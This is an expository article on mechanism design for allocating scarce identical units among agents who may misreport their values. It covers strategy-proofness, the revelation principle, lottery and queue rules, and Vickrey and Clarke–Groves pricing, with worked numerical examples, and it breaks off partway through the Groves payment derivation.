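# Allocating scarce units among people who may misreport: efficiency, revenue and the choice of price rule

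## What is the allocation problem, and why would anyone misreport?

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies how to choose the rules of a collective decision when the participants know things that the designer does not. In one of its basic problems, a planner or seller has a few identical, indivisible units of something, and more people want a unit than there are units. The planner must decide who gets them and what each person pays. Governments face this problem when they assign public housing, access to public facilities or licences (Kurashita and Sakai, 2025, *Egalitarian-equivalent and strategy-proof mechanisms in homogeneous multi-object allocation problems*). They also auction treasury bills and foreign exchange (Klemperer, 1999, *Auction Theory*).

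To put the units where they do the most good, or to earn the most from them, the planner needs to know what a unit is worth to each person. The planner can ask, but the answers determine who gets a unit and at what price, so people have a reason to give whichever answer benefits them most, even if it is false.

In *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders* (1961), Vickrey described the problem facing a public agency through which all trade in a commodity must pass. If the agency knew the competitive price, it could fix that price and let people trade at it. But most of the information it needs has to come from the buyers and sellers, who would understate their demand or supply, or hold back from trading, to try to move the price in their favor. The agency might withstand these tactics while conditions are stable, but when the competitive price keeps changing, it is much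 harder to track the price and to persuade traders that they can't influence it.

Leonid Hurwicz developed a general theory of this kind of problem in 1972. Economists had long studied how scarce resources limit a plan. Hurwicz added that a plan that relies on private information must also give people a reason to reveal it. In his Nobel lecture, *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, Myerson (2007) calls such requirements incentive constraints and sets them beside the older resource constraints.

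### The model

There are m identical units and n agents, with n larger than m. In the simplest version, each agent has unit demand, meaning that they want at most one unit. Agent i's value, vᵢ, is the most that the agent would pay for a unit. An outcome consists of a payment tᵢ and a number xᵢ for each agent, where xᵢ is 1 if the agent receives a unit and 0 otherwise. At most m of the xᵢ can equal 1, and the seller may keep some units. A rule, or mechanism, is a function from the agents' reports to an allocation and a list of payments. When the reports are bids, the agents are also called bidders.

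An agent with multi-unit demand has a list of marginal values instead of a single value. Each marginal value is the most the agent would pay for one more unit, given the units it already has. The agent's value for k units is the sum of the first k marginal values on the list.

Two small examples will serve throughout. Example 1 has two units and five agents with unit demand, whose values are 10, 8, 6, 3 and 1. Example 2 has three units and three bidders, each of whom has a use for more than one:

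| Bidder | First unit | Second unit | Third unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 7 | 2 |
| B | 9 | 4 | 1 |
| C | 6 | 3 | 0 |

The reader can see all these numbers. The seller knows none of them, and each agent knows only his or her own.

Both examples assume private values, meaning that an agent's value would not change if the agent learned what the others think. Klemperer contrasts this with an oil lease, which is worth the same to every bidder, though each must estimate its worth from different geological evidence. *Optimal Auction Design* (Myerson, 1981) uses a painting to show that both kinds of uncertainty can apply to the same object. A bidder may not know how much a rival enjoys looking at the painting, and finding out would not change the bidder's own value. But if the rival might know whether the painting is an old master or a copy, a sensible bidder would treat the rival's opinion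 as evidence.

A further assumption concerns money. Utility is quasi-linear if it equals the value of the units minus the payment, which for unit demand means

uᵢ = vᵢxᵢ − tᵢ.

Quasi-linear utility leaves out income effects. Someone who would pay 10 for a unit today might pay only 7 after losing half of her savings, but quasi-linear utility implies that she would pay 10 however much money she has. The simplification does little harm when the units are cheap. It is harder to defend for a house, and Kurashita and Sakai do not assume it.

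### What a rule should achieve

Write r for the full list of reports and r₋ᵢ for everyone's reports except agent i's. A rule is strategy-proof if no agent can ever gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. For every agent i, every true value vᵢ, every false report rᵢ and every list r₋ᵢ, it must be the case that

vᵢxᵢ(vᵢ, r₋ᵢ) − tᵢ(vᵢ, r₋ᵢ) ≥ vᵢxᵢ(rᵢ, r₋ᵢ) − tᵢ(rᵢ, r₋ᵢ).

The left side is the agent's utility from telling the truth, and the right side is the utility from the lie. Because the inequality is weak, a lie may leave the agent equally well off, but never better off. The condition applies to one agent at a time, so it does not protect against a group who agree on their reports beforehand.

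An outcome is efficient if no other allocation and payments would help someone without hurting another agent or the seller. The mention of the seller matters, because otherwise anyone could "improve" an outcome by handing out the seller's money. With quasi-linear utility the definition comes down to a single sum. Add the agents' utilities to the seller's revenue, taking the units to be worth nothing to the seller, and the payments cancel:

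Σ(vᵢxᵢ − tᵢ) + Σtᵢ = Σvᵢxᵢ.

When the total on the right is as large as it can be, nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. If it could be larger, some trade would benefit at least one person and harm nobody. Suppose that in Example 1 the agent with value 6 holds a unit and the agent with value 8 has none. If the second agent buys the unit from the first for 7, each is better off by 1 and the seller's revenue does not change. The efficient allocation therefore gives the two units to the agents with values 10 and 8, for a total of 18. In Example 2 the three highest marginal values are 10, 9 and 7, so A should have two units and B one, for a total of 26.

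Individual rationality means that an agent who reports truthfully never ends up worse off than by staying out, so vᵢxᵢ − tᵢ ≥ 0. No subsidy means that the rule never pays anyone to take part, so tᵢ ≥ 0. A weaker form of no subsidy applies only to agents who get no unit. Even this weaker form, together with individual rationality, implies that losers pay zero, because individual rationality rules out a positive payment and no subsidy rules out a negative one. Revenue is the sum of all payments, Σtᵢ.

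### A profitable lie

Suppose the seller in Example 1 uses the obvious rule, where the two agents with the highest reports win and each pays what they reported. If everyone is truthful, the agent with value 10 gets a unit, pays 10 and gains nothing. If that agent instead reports 6.01 while the others stay truthful, the reports are 8, 6.01, 6, 3 and 1, so the agent still wins, pays 6.01 and gains 3.99.

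The agent with value 8 can gain 1.99 in the same way. If both do it, the units still go to the agents who value them most, and only the seller's revenue suffers, falling from 18 to 12.02. But both agents had to know that the highest losing report would be 6. If the agent with value 10 expects it to be 4 and reports 5, while the others report truthfully, the units go to the agents with values 8 and 6, and total value drops from 18 to 14.

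Abolishing the payment does not prevent misreporting. If the highest reports win and nobody pays, everyone gains by exaggerating, as Nisan observes of the single-unit case in *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)*. The same agents who understate their values under one rule overstate them under the other, so a planner cannot correct the reports by a standard amount without first working out which kind of misreporting the rule encourages.

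### Best against anything, or best on average

A strategy is dominant if it is the agent's best choice whatever the others do. Strategy-proofness means that reporting truthfully is a dominant strategy for everyone. When winners pay their own reports, the agent with value 10 has no dominant strategy, because the best report is just above the one it has to beat, which depends on what the others report.

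Economists usually analyse such situations with a weaker idea, Bayesian equilibrium. The agents share beliefs about how likely the various values are, each follows a strategy that assigns a report to every value they might have, and each strategy is best on average given the others' strategies. Nisan works out a case with one unit and two bidders, Alice and Bob, whose values are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The higher bidder wins and pays their own bid. Suppose Bob always bids half his value. If Alice has value a and bids x, with x no more than ½, she wins whenever Bob's value is below 2x, which has probability 2x. Her expected gain is 2x(a − x), which is largest at x = a/2. The same reasoning applies to Bob, so it is an equilibrium for both to bid half their values.

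With N bidders the fraction rises to (N − 1)/N, so ten bidders would each bid nine tenths of their value. Vickrey derived this formula for the Dutch auction, in which the price falls until somebody accepts it. Klemperer explains that it carries over to sealed bids because a bidder in a Dutch auction chooses only the price at which to call out, which is the same decision as choosing a sealed bid. In these equilibria everyone bids below their value by the same proportion, so the unit still goes to the person with the highest value.

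Truthful reporting can be a Bayesian equilibrium, which is a weaker requirement than strategy-proofness. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007) notes that the incentive constraints then have to hold only in expectation, which makes them easier to satisfy. The designer gives up robustness in return. In a numerical example from Myerson's lecture, a seller values an object at either 0 or 80 and a buyer values it at either 100 or 20, with each value equally likely. A mediator asks each of them privately for a value. If the mediator recommends trade whenever the buyer's reported value is higher, at a price halfway between the two reports, a seller with value 0 expects a profit of 30 from reporting honestly and 45 from claiming 80.

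Myerson changes the prices and has the mediator cancel one trade in six when the reports are 0 and 20 or 80 and 100. That seller now gets 33.33 on average whether he is honest or lies, so honesty is an equilibrium. But a seller who finds out that the buyer has reported 100 would get 50 by being honest and about 67 by lying. Under a strategy-proof rule, the seller would have no reason to lie even after seeing the buyer's report.

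### The revelation principle

A designer could invent endless rules, with several rounds of bidding, entry fees or complicated messages. A theorem called the revelation principle narrows the search to direct rules, in which agents simply report their values. For any equilibrium of any rule, there is a direct rule with an equilibrium in which all agents report truthfully and the allocation and payments are the same.

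The proof is short. Take any rule h, which turns messages into outcomes, and an equilibrium in which agent i with value vᵢ sends the message sᵢ(vᵢ). Now build a direct rule that collects the values and applies the agents' strategies for them:

h*(v₁, …, vₙ) = h(s₁(v₁), …, sₙ(vₙ)).

If everyone reports truthfully, h* gives the same outcome that h gave in equilibrium. If agent i could gain under h* by reporting wᵢ instead of the true value vᵢ, then agent i could also have gained under h by sending sᵢ(wᵢ) instead of sᵢ(vᵢ), so sᵢ would not have been an equilibrium strategy. As Myerson put it in 1981, a successful liar under the new rule would have been "lying to himself" under the old one. The same argument shows that h* is strategy-proof if each sᵢ was a dominant strategy, meaning that it was best against every possible message from the others.

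For Alice and Bob, the construction gives a rule under which both report their values, the higher report wins and the winner pays half their report. If Bob is truthful and Alice reports r, she wins with probability r and expects to gain r(a − r/2). This is largest when r equals her value a, so truthful reporting is an equilibrium. But the rule is not strategy-proof, since if Alice's value were 0.8 and she knew that Bob had reported 0.2, she would report just above 0.2. The revelation principle preserves the kind of equilibrium the designer started with but does not make it stronger.

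Allan Gibbard formulated the first version of the revelation principle in 1973, in the same paper as his version of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem on the limits of strategy-proof rules. Several researchers independently extended the principle to Bayesian equilibrium over the following years. It is mainly used to prove that a goal is unattainable, because if no truthful direct rule achieves the goal, no other procedure can achieve it in equilibrium.

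Real auctions need not be direct. Nisan points out that a procedure with several rounds can greatly reduce how much the participants have to communicate or compute. The guarantee is also incomplete, because truthful reporting is one equilibrium of the direct rule, but the rule may have others with worse outcomes, and the agents might settle on one of those. Eric Maskin gave the first general treatment of this problem in 1977. *Principal Revelations of the Revelation Principle* (2026) addresses it for agents whose values are independent and who choose from a finite set of reports, making truthful reporting the only equilibrium by changing the payments but not the allocation.

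### Efficiency, revenue and strategy-proofness

A seller who already knew the values in Example 1 could charge one agent 10 and another 8. This would give the units to the agents who value them most and raise 18, the most that any seller could get from willing buyers. Efficiency, revenue and strategy-proofness conflict because the seller has to ask the agents for their values.

Strategy-proofness is easy to achieve on its own. A seller who posts a price of 9 and sells to anyone who accepts it gives nobody a reason to lie. In Example 1, that seller earns 9 and keeps the second unit, although one of the agents without a unit values it at 8. Combining strategy-proofness with efficiency is harder, and in some settings impossible. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, Hurwicz proved in 1972 that in a standard exchange economy, no strategy-proof rule that leaves every participant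 at least as well off as before can guarantee an efficient outcome.

Maximizing revenue can require yet another allocation. Myerson showed in 1981 that the auction with the highest expected revenue sometimes does not sell to the highest bidder. Honest reports can also be expensive to obtain. Vickrey found payments that would lead the buyers and sellers in his public market to report correctly. The Vickrey rule uses the same idea and charges each winner the value that the others lose because that winner takes part. But in Vickrey's market, the agency would have had to pay suppliers more than it took in from purchasers. Every cheaper variant he considered either required outside knowledge of the right price or gave the traders a direct reason to misreport again.

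## How well can units be allocated without payments?

Many planners allocate goods without charging for them. Basteck (2025), in *An Axiomatization of the Random Priority Rule*, gives the examples of housing associations assigning apartments to tenants and towns assigning daycare places to children. Without payments, the planner's task resembles an election because people report how they rank the possible outcomes and a rule picks one. Social choice theory studies such rules, and its best-known result on honest reporting is negative.

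### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Suppose there are at least three alternatives and each voter may rank them in any order, without ties. A social choice function takes every voter's ranking and selects one alternative. It is unanimous if an alternative wins whenever every voter ranks it first, and dictatorial if the same voter's first choice always wins. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem states that a unanimous social choice function is strategy-proof if and only if it is dictatorial.

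Under plurality voting, a voter whose favorite has no chance does better by voting for whichever of the two leaders they prefer. With only two alternatives, majority rule removes this incentive to misreport, because a vote against one's favorite can only help the other side. *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* (Gibbard, 1973) derives the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from a more general theorem about games, which implies that replacing rankings with another kind of ballot does not avoid the result.

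The short proof in *A Missing Proof of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem* (Ninjbat, 2018) uses decisive groups of voters. A group is decisive if an alternative wins whenever every member ranks it first. Unanimity means that the group of all voters is decisive. The proof shows that every decisive group with two or more members contains a smaller decisive group. Repeating this step eventually leaves one decisive voter, who is a dictator.

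To see why the group shrinks, suppose that one member, Ann, and everyone outside the group rank a first and b last, while the other members rank b first and a last. Ninjbat shows that the winner must then be a or b. If b wins, it wins even though everyone except those other members ranks it last. Those members can then secure b however the rest vote, because anyone who could stop b by changing their ranking would gain by lying. A further step extends their power to every alternative. If a wins instead, Ninjbat changes the other voters' rankings one at a time, until Ann alone ranks a first and everyone else ranks it last. Because somebody would otherwise gain from a false ranking, a must still win at each step, which makes Ann decisive on her own.

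The argument applies only if voters might rank the outcomes in any order. This is not true when allocating private goods, because each agent cares only about his or her own share. There are ten ways to give the two units in Example 1 to the five agents. The agent with value 10 gets a unit in four of them, and is indifferent among those four and among the other six. Because this indifference excludes so many rankings, a rule can be strategy-proof without letting one person decide everything.

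### Taking turns

The simplest such rule is serial dictatorship, in which the planner fixes an order of the agents in advance. The first agent takes her favorite object, the second takes his favorite among those left, and so on until the objects or the agents run out.

If agents report rankings and the planner chooses for them, no agent can gain by misreporting. An agent's report affects neither her place in the order nor which objects are left when her turn comes. She then gets the remaining object she ranked highest, so a false ranking cannot get her one she likes more.

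The result is also Pareto efficient, meaning efficient when no money can change hands. To improve on an agent's choice, the planner would have to give her something an earlier agent took. That agent would then need something from an even earlier one, and the chain eventually reaches somebody who already has the best object available.

Svensson (1999) showed that the only strategy-proof rules that are also neutral and nonbossy are serial dictatorships. Neutral means that the names of the objects don't matter, and nonbossy means that no agent can change what others receive without changing what he receives. According to *Incentives and Efficiency in Constrained Allocation Mechanisms* (2020), if agents may receive several objects, the only Pareto efficient rules that protect against lies by groups as well as individuals are sequential dictatorships, in which earlier choices may determine who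 chooses next. Papai (1996) likewise concluded that, for private goods of this kind, only bossy rules avoid the consequences of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem.

Serial dictatorship disadvantages whoever chooses last. Random priority addresses this by drawing the order at random before the agents choose, with each of the n! orders equally likely. Honest reporting is best under every order, and the reports don't affect the draw, so honest reporting is also best on average. Basteck notes that this holds however strongly an agent prefers one object to another.

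Economists long wondered whether any other rule had the same advantages. Pycia and Troyan (2024), in *The Random Priority Mechanism is Uniquely Simple, Efficient, and Fair*, proved that none does when there are n agents and n different objects; *Econometrica* published the result in 2026. They define the three words in the title as follows:

- **Simple** means obviously strategy-proof. Whenever an agent has to choose, the worst result of following the honest plan is at least as good as the best result of departing from it.
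- **Efficient** means Pareto efficient, whatever the agents' preferences and whatever the random draw.
- **Fair** means symmetric. If two agents exchange preferences, they also exchange their chances of getting each object, and nobody else's chances change.

Any rule with these properties gives every allocation the same probability as random priority does, even if the procedure looks quite different. In one of Pycia and Troyan's examples, three agents divide the objects x, y and z. The agent who moves first may take x, take y or pass. Assigning the three roles at random makes the procedure symmetric. For any set of preferences, each of the six role assignments then corresponds to one of the six orders of a serial dictatorship and produces the same allocation as that order. The hard part of the proof is constructing such a correspondence for any number of agents.

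Random priority is not the only rule that meets weaker conditions. Basteck and Ehlers (2025), in *On (constrained) efficiency of strategy-proof random assignment*, found another rule that is strategy-proof and Pareto efficient and gives agents with the same preferences the same chances. Basteck's own characterization of random priority replaces obvious strategy-proofness with the requirement that an allocation must not become less likely if every agent comes to rank his or her share of it at least as high as before. Unlike Pycia and Troyan's result, it allows for several copies of the same object. It also covers the version of random priority in which agents submit rankings in advance, as Amsterdam's secondary schools ask students to do. That version is strategy-proof but not obviously strategy-proof.

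### Rankings without intensity

None of these results concerns how much anyone gains. In Example 1 everybody prefers a unit to nothing, so all five agents submit the same ranking. Every one of the ten allocations is Pareto efficient, including the one that gives the units to the agents with values 3 and 1. Random priority amounts to a lottery, in which each agent has a chance of 2/5. The expected total value is

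2/5 × (10 + 8 + 6 + 3 + 1) = 11.2,

against 18 for the best allocation. *Social welfare in one-sided matchings* (2014) includes a proof that random priority always has some chance of producing the best allocation. Here that chance is one in ten, and the worst allocation, with a total value of 4, is just as likely.

Asking for values instead of rankings would not help, because every agent would submit the report that gave the best chance of a free unit. Under a strategy-proof rule, an agent's chance of getting a unit can therefore depend only on the other agents' reports.

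Suppose that the rule treats the agents alike and always hands out both units. If all five report the same value, each has a 2/5 chance of getting a unit. If one of them changes his report, his own chance stays at 2/5. The other four, whose reports are still identical, share the remaining 8/5 equally, so each of them also still has a chance of 2/5. The same reasoning applies as each further agent changes her report, so every agent's chance is always 2/5. Every strategy-proof rule of this kind therefore yields exactly 11.2.

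When the objects differ, agents can express how strongly they want each one by giving up some chance of one object for a better chance of another. *A Pseudo-Market Approach to Allocation with Priorities* (He, Miralles and colleagues, 2017) proposes giving agents token money to buy these chances. Its rule is not fully strategy-proof, although the incentive to misreport disappears as the market grows. More generally, no strategy-proof rule for three or more agents can treat equals alike and always distribute the chances efficiently, according to a 1990 theorem by Lin Zhou that Pycia and Troyan cite. Tokens do not help when the units are identical and each agent wants only one. If the tokens have no other use, everyone spends all of them on the same thing, and the outcome is the same as the lottery.

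### Dividing a good by ideal amounts

Reports contain more information when people want different quantities. Suppose a planner has to divide a fixed amount of something, such as hours of work, and each agent has an ideal amount and is worse off the further they are from it in either direction. Yves Sprumont's 1991 analysis of this problem centered on the uniform rule, which involves no prices and so is different from uniform pricing.

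The rule uses a common amount, λ, which the planner sets so that the agents' shares add up to the supply. If the ideal amounts add up to more than the supply, each agent receives the smaller of their ideal amount and λ. If they add up to less, each agent receives the larger of the two. With 12 hours to divide and ideal amounts of 2, 6 and 9, λ is 5 and the shares are 2, 5 and 5.

The agent who wants 2 hours has no reason to lie. The agent who wants 6 would like one more hour but can't get it, because any report above 5 leaves his share at 5 and any report below 5 reduces it. Bonifacio (2025), in *Pareto-undominated strategy-proof rules in economies with multidimensional single-peaked preferences*, cites a proof by Stephen Ching that only the uniform rule is strategy-proof, efficient and equally good to agents with the same preferences. The result depends on there being a single good. With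 several goods, a rule that is both strategy-proof and efficient requires a dictator, even if there are only two agents. *Obvious manipulations, consistency, and the uniform rule* (2024) shows that the uniform rule remains unique under a weaker incentive condition, which rules out only the lies that are easy to spot, if the planner adds two requirements. The first is that anyone whose ideal is an equal share gets one. The second is that if some agents leave with their shares, the rule doesn't change the shares of those who remain.

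In Example 1, the planner could divide chances of a unit instead of hours. Everyone would most like to get one for certain, so the uniform rule sets λ at 2/5 and gives the same result as the lottery. The rule does much better in Example 2, where each of the three bidders would like at least two free units. It gives them one each, for a total value of 10 + 9 + 6 = 25, compared with a best possible total of 26. Equal division works well because each bidder's first unit is worth much more than the later ones. If the bidders instead took turns, each taking as many units as they liked, and A went first, A would take all three, for a total of 19.

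People do not always reach the outcome the uniform rule is meant to produce. In *Testing the simplicity of strategy-proof mechanisms*, Brown, Stephenson and Velez (2024) put 160 subjects in pairs and had each pair divide 20 units. Each subject earned 20 points minus the distance between their share and their ideal amount, and could see their partner's ideal amount. When both subjects simply submitted a report, they reached the uniform rule's outcome 49% of the time.

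Even that figure overstates how well the pairs did. They reached the correct outcome in 79% and 87% of cases with the two sets of ideal amounts for which it was an equal split, but in only 21% to 42% of cases with the other sets. In one of those, the ideal amounts were 16 and 4, so both subjects could have had exactly what they wanted, yet only 27% of pairs did. A subject who reports 10 forces an equal split whatever the partner reports. The partner then loses nothing by reporting 10 too, so both can stay with a poor outcome even though honesty would never have hurt either of them.

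Success rose to 74% when subjects could see each other's tentative reports and adjust their own before a deadline. Only 24 subjects took part in that version, so the size of its advantage is uncertain, but it had the highest success rate for every set of ideal amounts. An obviously strategy-proof version, in which the shares moved step by step until someone stopped, did no better than simple reporting.

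### Waiting instead of paying

A planner who can't charge money can still make a unit hard to get, by making people queue or fill in long forms. Those who want a unit most will put up with the most, so this effort screens applicants much as a price does. But a payment goes to the seller, or could go back to the agents, while nobody receives the hours people spend queuing. Jason Hartline and Tim Roughgarden studied rules that screen in this way in *Optimal Mechanism Design and Money Burning* (2008), and judged each rule by the value of the units to the agents who get them, minus the burden on the agents.

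Suppose the values in Example 1 are in hours, so the agent with value 10 would queue for up to ten hours. If the units go to the two who wait longest, the agent with value 6 gives up after six hours, and the agents with values 10 and 8 win. The total value is 18, but the winners have spent 12 hours waiting, so the net gain is 6, compared with 11.2 under the lottery. The agent with value 10 gains 4 on average either way, and everyone else does worse under the queue.

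With values of 10, 8, 1, 1 and 1, a queue does better than a lottery. The winners wait only one hour each and keep 16 between them, against 8.4 under a lottery. A mixture of the two can also be best. With the original values, a lottery in which each winner has to do a chore lasting slightly over an hour would deter only the agent with value 1, and would leave the agents with about 11.5 in total. These comparisons assume that losing an hour is equally bad for everyone. If it isn't, a queue also favors people with time to spare, who may not be the ones who need a unit most.

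The planner usually doesn't know the values but may know how they are distributed. Hartline and Roughgarden, and later Daniele Condorelli in *What Money Can't Buy* (2012), found the condition that decides between a lottery and screening. Let F(v) be the probability that an agent's value is below v, and f(v) the density of values at v, with values starting from zero. An agent with a higher value could always report v. If the rule improves the chances of agents with value v, it must therefore also make everyone above them better off, or they would copy that report. A share 1 − F(v) of the agents benefits, while the number of extra units needed is proportional to f(v). Each extra unit that goes to agents with value v thus adds

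(1 − F(v)) / f(v)

to the agents' total gain after costs.

If this ratio falls as v rises, the planner would like to favor agents with low values. No rule can do that, because agents with higher values would want the better chance even more and would copy the low-value report to get it. The best available rule is a lottery that gives everyone the same chance. If the ratio rises with v, as it does when a few people value a unit far more than the rest, the gain from screening exceeds the loss it causes.

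Suppose two agents compete for one unit. If their values are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the ratio is 1 − v, which falls as v rises. A lottery then gives the agents 1/2 on average, while a queue leaves them the average gap between their values, which is 1/3. If instead the probability of a value above v is 1/(1 + v)², very high values are more common and the ratio is (1 + v)/2, which rises with v. The lottery then gives the agents 1 on average, and the queue gives them 4/3.

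## Which price rules make truthful reporting safe?

When five agents all want a free unit, a planner who treats them alike can do no better than a lottery. Charging for the unit can improve on this, because an agent who values it at 10 will accept a price that an agent who values it at 3 would refuse. But the planner still has to base the price on what the agents report.

### Price lists

Consider one agent, and hold everybody else's reports fixed. Each report this agent could send leads to some number of units and some payment. A rule is strategy-proof exactly when, for every agent and every set of reports from the others, two conditions hold:

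1. The agent's payment depends only on how many units the agent receives. Each number of units that the agent could obtain therefore has a single price, which the agent's own report cannot change.
2. The rule gives the agent the best item on this price list, meaning the number of units for which the reported value minus the price is largest.

Nisan proves a more general version, in which the list has a price for every outcome, not just for numbers of units. The conditions are sufficient because a lie can only get the agent a different item on the same list, and an honest report already gets the best one.

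The first condition is necessary because, without it, two reports could each get the agent one unit at different prices, say 5 and 4. If the truthful report leads to the price of 5, the agent will send the other one instead. The second condition is necessary because the agent can get any item on the list by sending some report. If the truthful report leads to an inferior item, the agent can send the report that leads to a better one.

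Charging winners their own reports breaks the first condition, since the agent with value 10 in Example 1 pays 10 for a unit if he reports 10, but only 6.01 if he reports 6.01. Giving the units free to the agents who report the highest values breaks the second condition. The price of a unit is then zero for everyone, but the agent with value 6 gets nothing if he reports honestly and a unit if he reports 11.

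### One unit per agent

If each agent wants at most one unit and losers pay nothing, the price list has at most two items: no unit for 0, and one unit for some price c. An honest agent should win if his value is above c and lose if it is below. The price must therefore equal the threshold above which his report wins, which Nisan calls the critical value. If a higher report never turns a win into a loss, charging each winner this threshold makes the rule strategy-proof.

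Such a rule need not be efficient. Suppose the planner in Example 1 wants to favor the agent with value 6, and doubles his report before ranking the agents. His report then counts as 12, so he wins alongside the agent with value 10. He would have won with any report above 4, so he pays 4. The other winner had to report more than 8, so he pays 8. Everyone can safely tell the truth, but the total value is 16 instead of 18.

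Now suppose there is one unit and the planner wants it to go to the agent who values it most. An agent wins by reporting more than anyone else, so the threshold is the highest of the other reports. The winner pays this threshold, which is the second-highest report overall. This is the second-price auction, which Vickrey proposed for sealed bids in 1961.

Vickrey argued that bidding one's true value is safe when the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Bidding less cannot lower the price, and it risks losing the object when the price would have been acceptable. Bidding more wins additional auctions only when the price is above one's value. He designed the rule to reproduce the result of an ordinary rising-bid auction, where bidding stops at about the second-highest value because only one interested bidder remains. He also expected it to save effort, because a bidder can concentrate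 on what the object is worth to her instead of estimating what her rivals will offer.

A price below the threshold makes truthful reporting unsafe, just as a price above it does. Vickrey showed that charging the third-highest bid, for example, would encourage people to bid too much. Suppose the five agents of Example 1 compete for a single unit at the third-highest report. The agent with value 8 could report 11, beat the agent with value 10 and pay only 6.

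With m units, an agent wins by beating all but m − 1 of the others, so the threshold is the m-th highest of the other agents' reports. For each winner, this is the highest rejected bid, or the (m + 1)-th highest report overall. In Example 1, the agent with value 10 faces reports of 8, 6, 3 and 1, the second-highest of which is 6. The agent with value 8 faces 10, 6, 3 and 1, so her price is also 6. The agent with value 6 would have to pay 8 and is better off without a unit. Both winners pay 6, so the seller earns 12 and the winners keep 4 and 2. Under a queue, the winners would also have kept 6 in total, but nobody would have received the other 12.

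Sellers of several identical items sometimes charge everyone the last accepted bid, which in Example 1 would be 8. The price then depends on the winners' own reports. The agent with value 8 could report 6.01, still win, and pay 6.01. The agent with value 10 could do the same, since his report would then be the lowest winning one. Vickrey thought this rule was better than charging winners their own bids, because any one bidder is less likely to affect the price. But he pointed out that only charging the first rejected bid makes it safe for each bidder to report the full value. He expected first-rejected-bid pricing to bring in as much on average as what he called the "greedier" method, since people would bid more.

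Selling the units one after another in separate second-price auctions does not make truthful reporting safe either. If everyone is honest in the first sale of Example 1, the agent with value 10 wins and pays 8. If he stayed out, the agent with value 8 would win the first unit, and he could then buy the second for 6. Vickrey calculated the equilibrium for two units and N bidders whose values are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Each bidder bids (N − 2)/(N − 1) of their value in the first sale, which is three quarters when there are five bidders. The average price in each sale is then the same as if the units had been sold together. But when bidders have different expectations about different rivals' values, the units may not go to the people who value them most.

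### Several units per agent

When agents want more than one unit, each needs a longer price list. The lists must also be set so that if every agent takes the best item on their own list, these choices together produce the efficient allocation.

The way to achieve this is to charge each agent for what the others give up. If agent i takes k units, the others have m − k to share instead of m. As long as nobody's marginal values rise from one unit to the next, the others lose the k lowest of their m highest bids. The first unit that agent i takes therefore costs the m-th highest bid of the others, the second costs the next one up, and in general

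price of the k-th unit = the (m − k + 1)-th highest bid of the others.

This is the Vickrey rule for identical units. In Example 2, with three units, it produces these lists:

| Bidder | Own values | Others' bids, in order | Prices of first, second and third unit | Units bought | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 7, 2 | 9, 6, 4, 3, 1, 0 | 4, 6, 9 | 2 | 10 |
| B | 9, 4, 1 | 10, 7, 6, 3, 2, 0 | 6, 7, 10 | 1 | 6 |
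| C | 6, 3, 0 | 10, 9, 7, 4, 2, 1 | 7, 9, 10 | 0 | 0 |

A buys a first unit worth 10 for 4 and a second worth 7 for 6, for a total gain of 7. A declines a third unit, which is worth 2 to A but costs 9. Claiming to want only one unit would give A a gain of 6, and buying all three would give a gain of zero. B gains 3, the seller earns 16, and the allocation is efficient.

The bidders want exactly three units between them because each agent wants to buy a unit at the listed price precisely when the efficient allocation gives it to her, ties aside. Agent i's k-th bid comes after k − 1 higher bids of her own, so it is among the m highest bids overall exactly when no more than m − k of the others' bids exceed it. This means that it exceeds their (m − k + 1)-th highest bid, which is the listed price of her k-th unit.

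### Vickrey's doubts about buyers of several units

Vickrey described these payments for his public agency that handles all trade. For each successive unit, a supplier would receive, and a buyer would pay, the price that would have cleared the market if that trader had stopped at that unit. This rule gives the same list of prices for A in Example 2. If A took one unit, B and C would compete for the other two, and their highest rejected bid would be 4. If A took two, they would compete for one, and their highest rejected bid would be 6. If A took all three, it would be 9.

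Vickrey did not recommend the scheme. A seller with a fixed stock does not need the subsidy the public agency would have, but he noted that such a seller would still care about earning less than the competitive price. If the seller in Example 2 knew the bidders' values and posted a price just above 6, the bidders would buy exactly three units and pay slightly more than 18 in total, compared with 16 under the Vickrey rule.

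Vickrey also objected that the scheme favors large traders. A pays an average of 5 per unit, while B pays 6. Traders can exploit this by merging, because they no longer count as each other's competitors. If B and C merged, their three highest bids would be 9, 6 and 4, and they would face only A's bids of 10, 7 and 2. They would still buy one unit, but for 2 instead of 6.

The rule has another weakness, which strategy-proofness does not prevent. Vickrey observed that traders have a common interest in distorting the parts of their reports that do not affect what they themselves trade. In Example 2, C wins nothing, and would still win nothing if it bid 3 for its first unit instead of 6. But A would then pay 7 instead of 10, B would pay 3 instead of 6, and the seller's revenue would fall from 16 to 10. C gains nothing directly from lowering its bid, so the rule remains strategy-proof, but C also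 loses nothing by helping A and B.

The simpler rule, in which everyone pays the highest rejected bid, does not make truthful reporting safe for buyers who want more than one unit. Vickrey warned against treating someone who wants two units as if she were two people who each want one, because her bid for the second unit may set the price she pays for the first. She therefore has an incentive to bid less for later units, which became known as demand reduction.

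He also considered asking each bidder to name a single quantity and the most they would pay per unit for it, with the first unsuccessful bid setting the price. Bidders would have good reason to state the true average value of the quantity they named. But they would have to guess the final price to choose that quantity, and bad guesses would make the allocation inefficient. The seller would also have too little information from these bids to find the efficient allocation.

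All these rules assume private values. *An Ex-Post Efficient Auction* extends Vickrey's multi-unit rule to cases where a bidder's value depends on what other bidders know.

### Clarke and Groves payments

According to Ausubel and Milgrom's *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction*, Vickrey's discovery attracted little attention for about a decade. Edward Clarke (1971), studying public goods, and Theodore Groves (1973), studying teams, then developed more general versions. Their payment rules make truthful reporting safe for any collective decision, provided that utility is quasi-linear.

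Let a be the outcome that maximizes the total reported value, and let vⱼ(a) be its reported value to agent j. Under a Groves rule, agent i pays

tᵢ = hᵢ(r₋ᵢ) − Σⱼ≠ᵢ vⱼ(a),

where hᵢ may be any function of the other agents' reports. The sum is the value of the outcome to everyone except agent i, so the rule in effect hands agent i an amount equal to what all the others gain. Agent i's utility is then

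vᵢ(a) − tᵢ = vᵢ(a) + Σⱼ≠ᵢ vⱼ(a) − hᵢ(r₋ᵢ).

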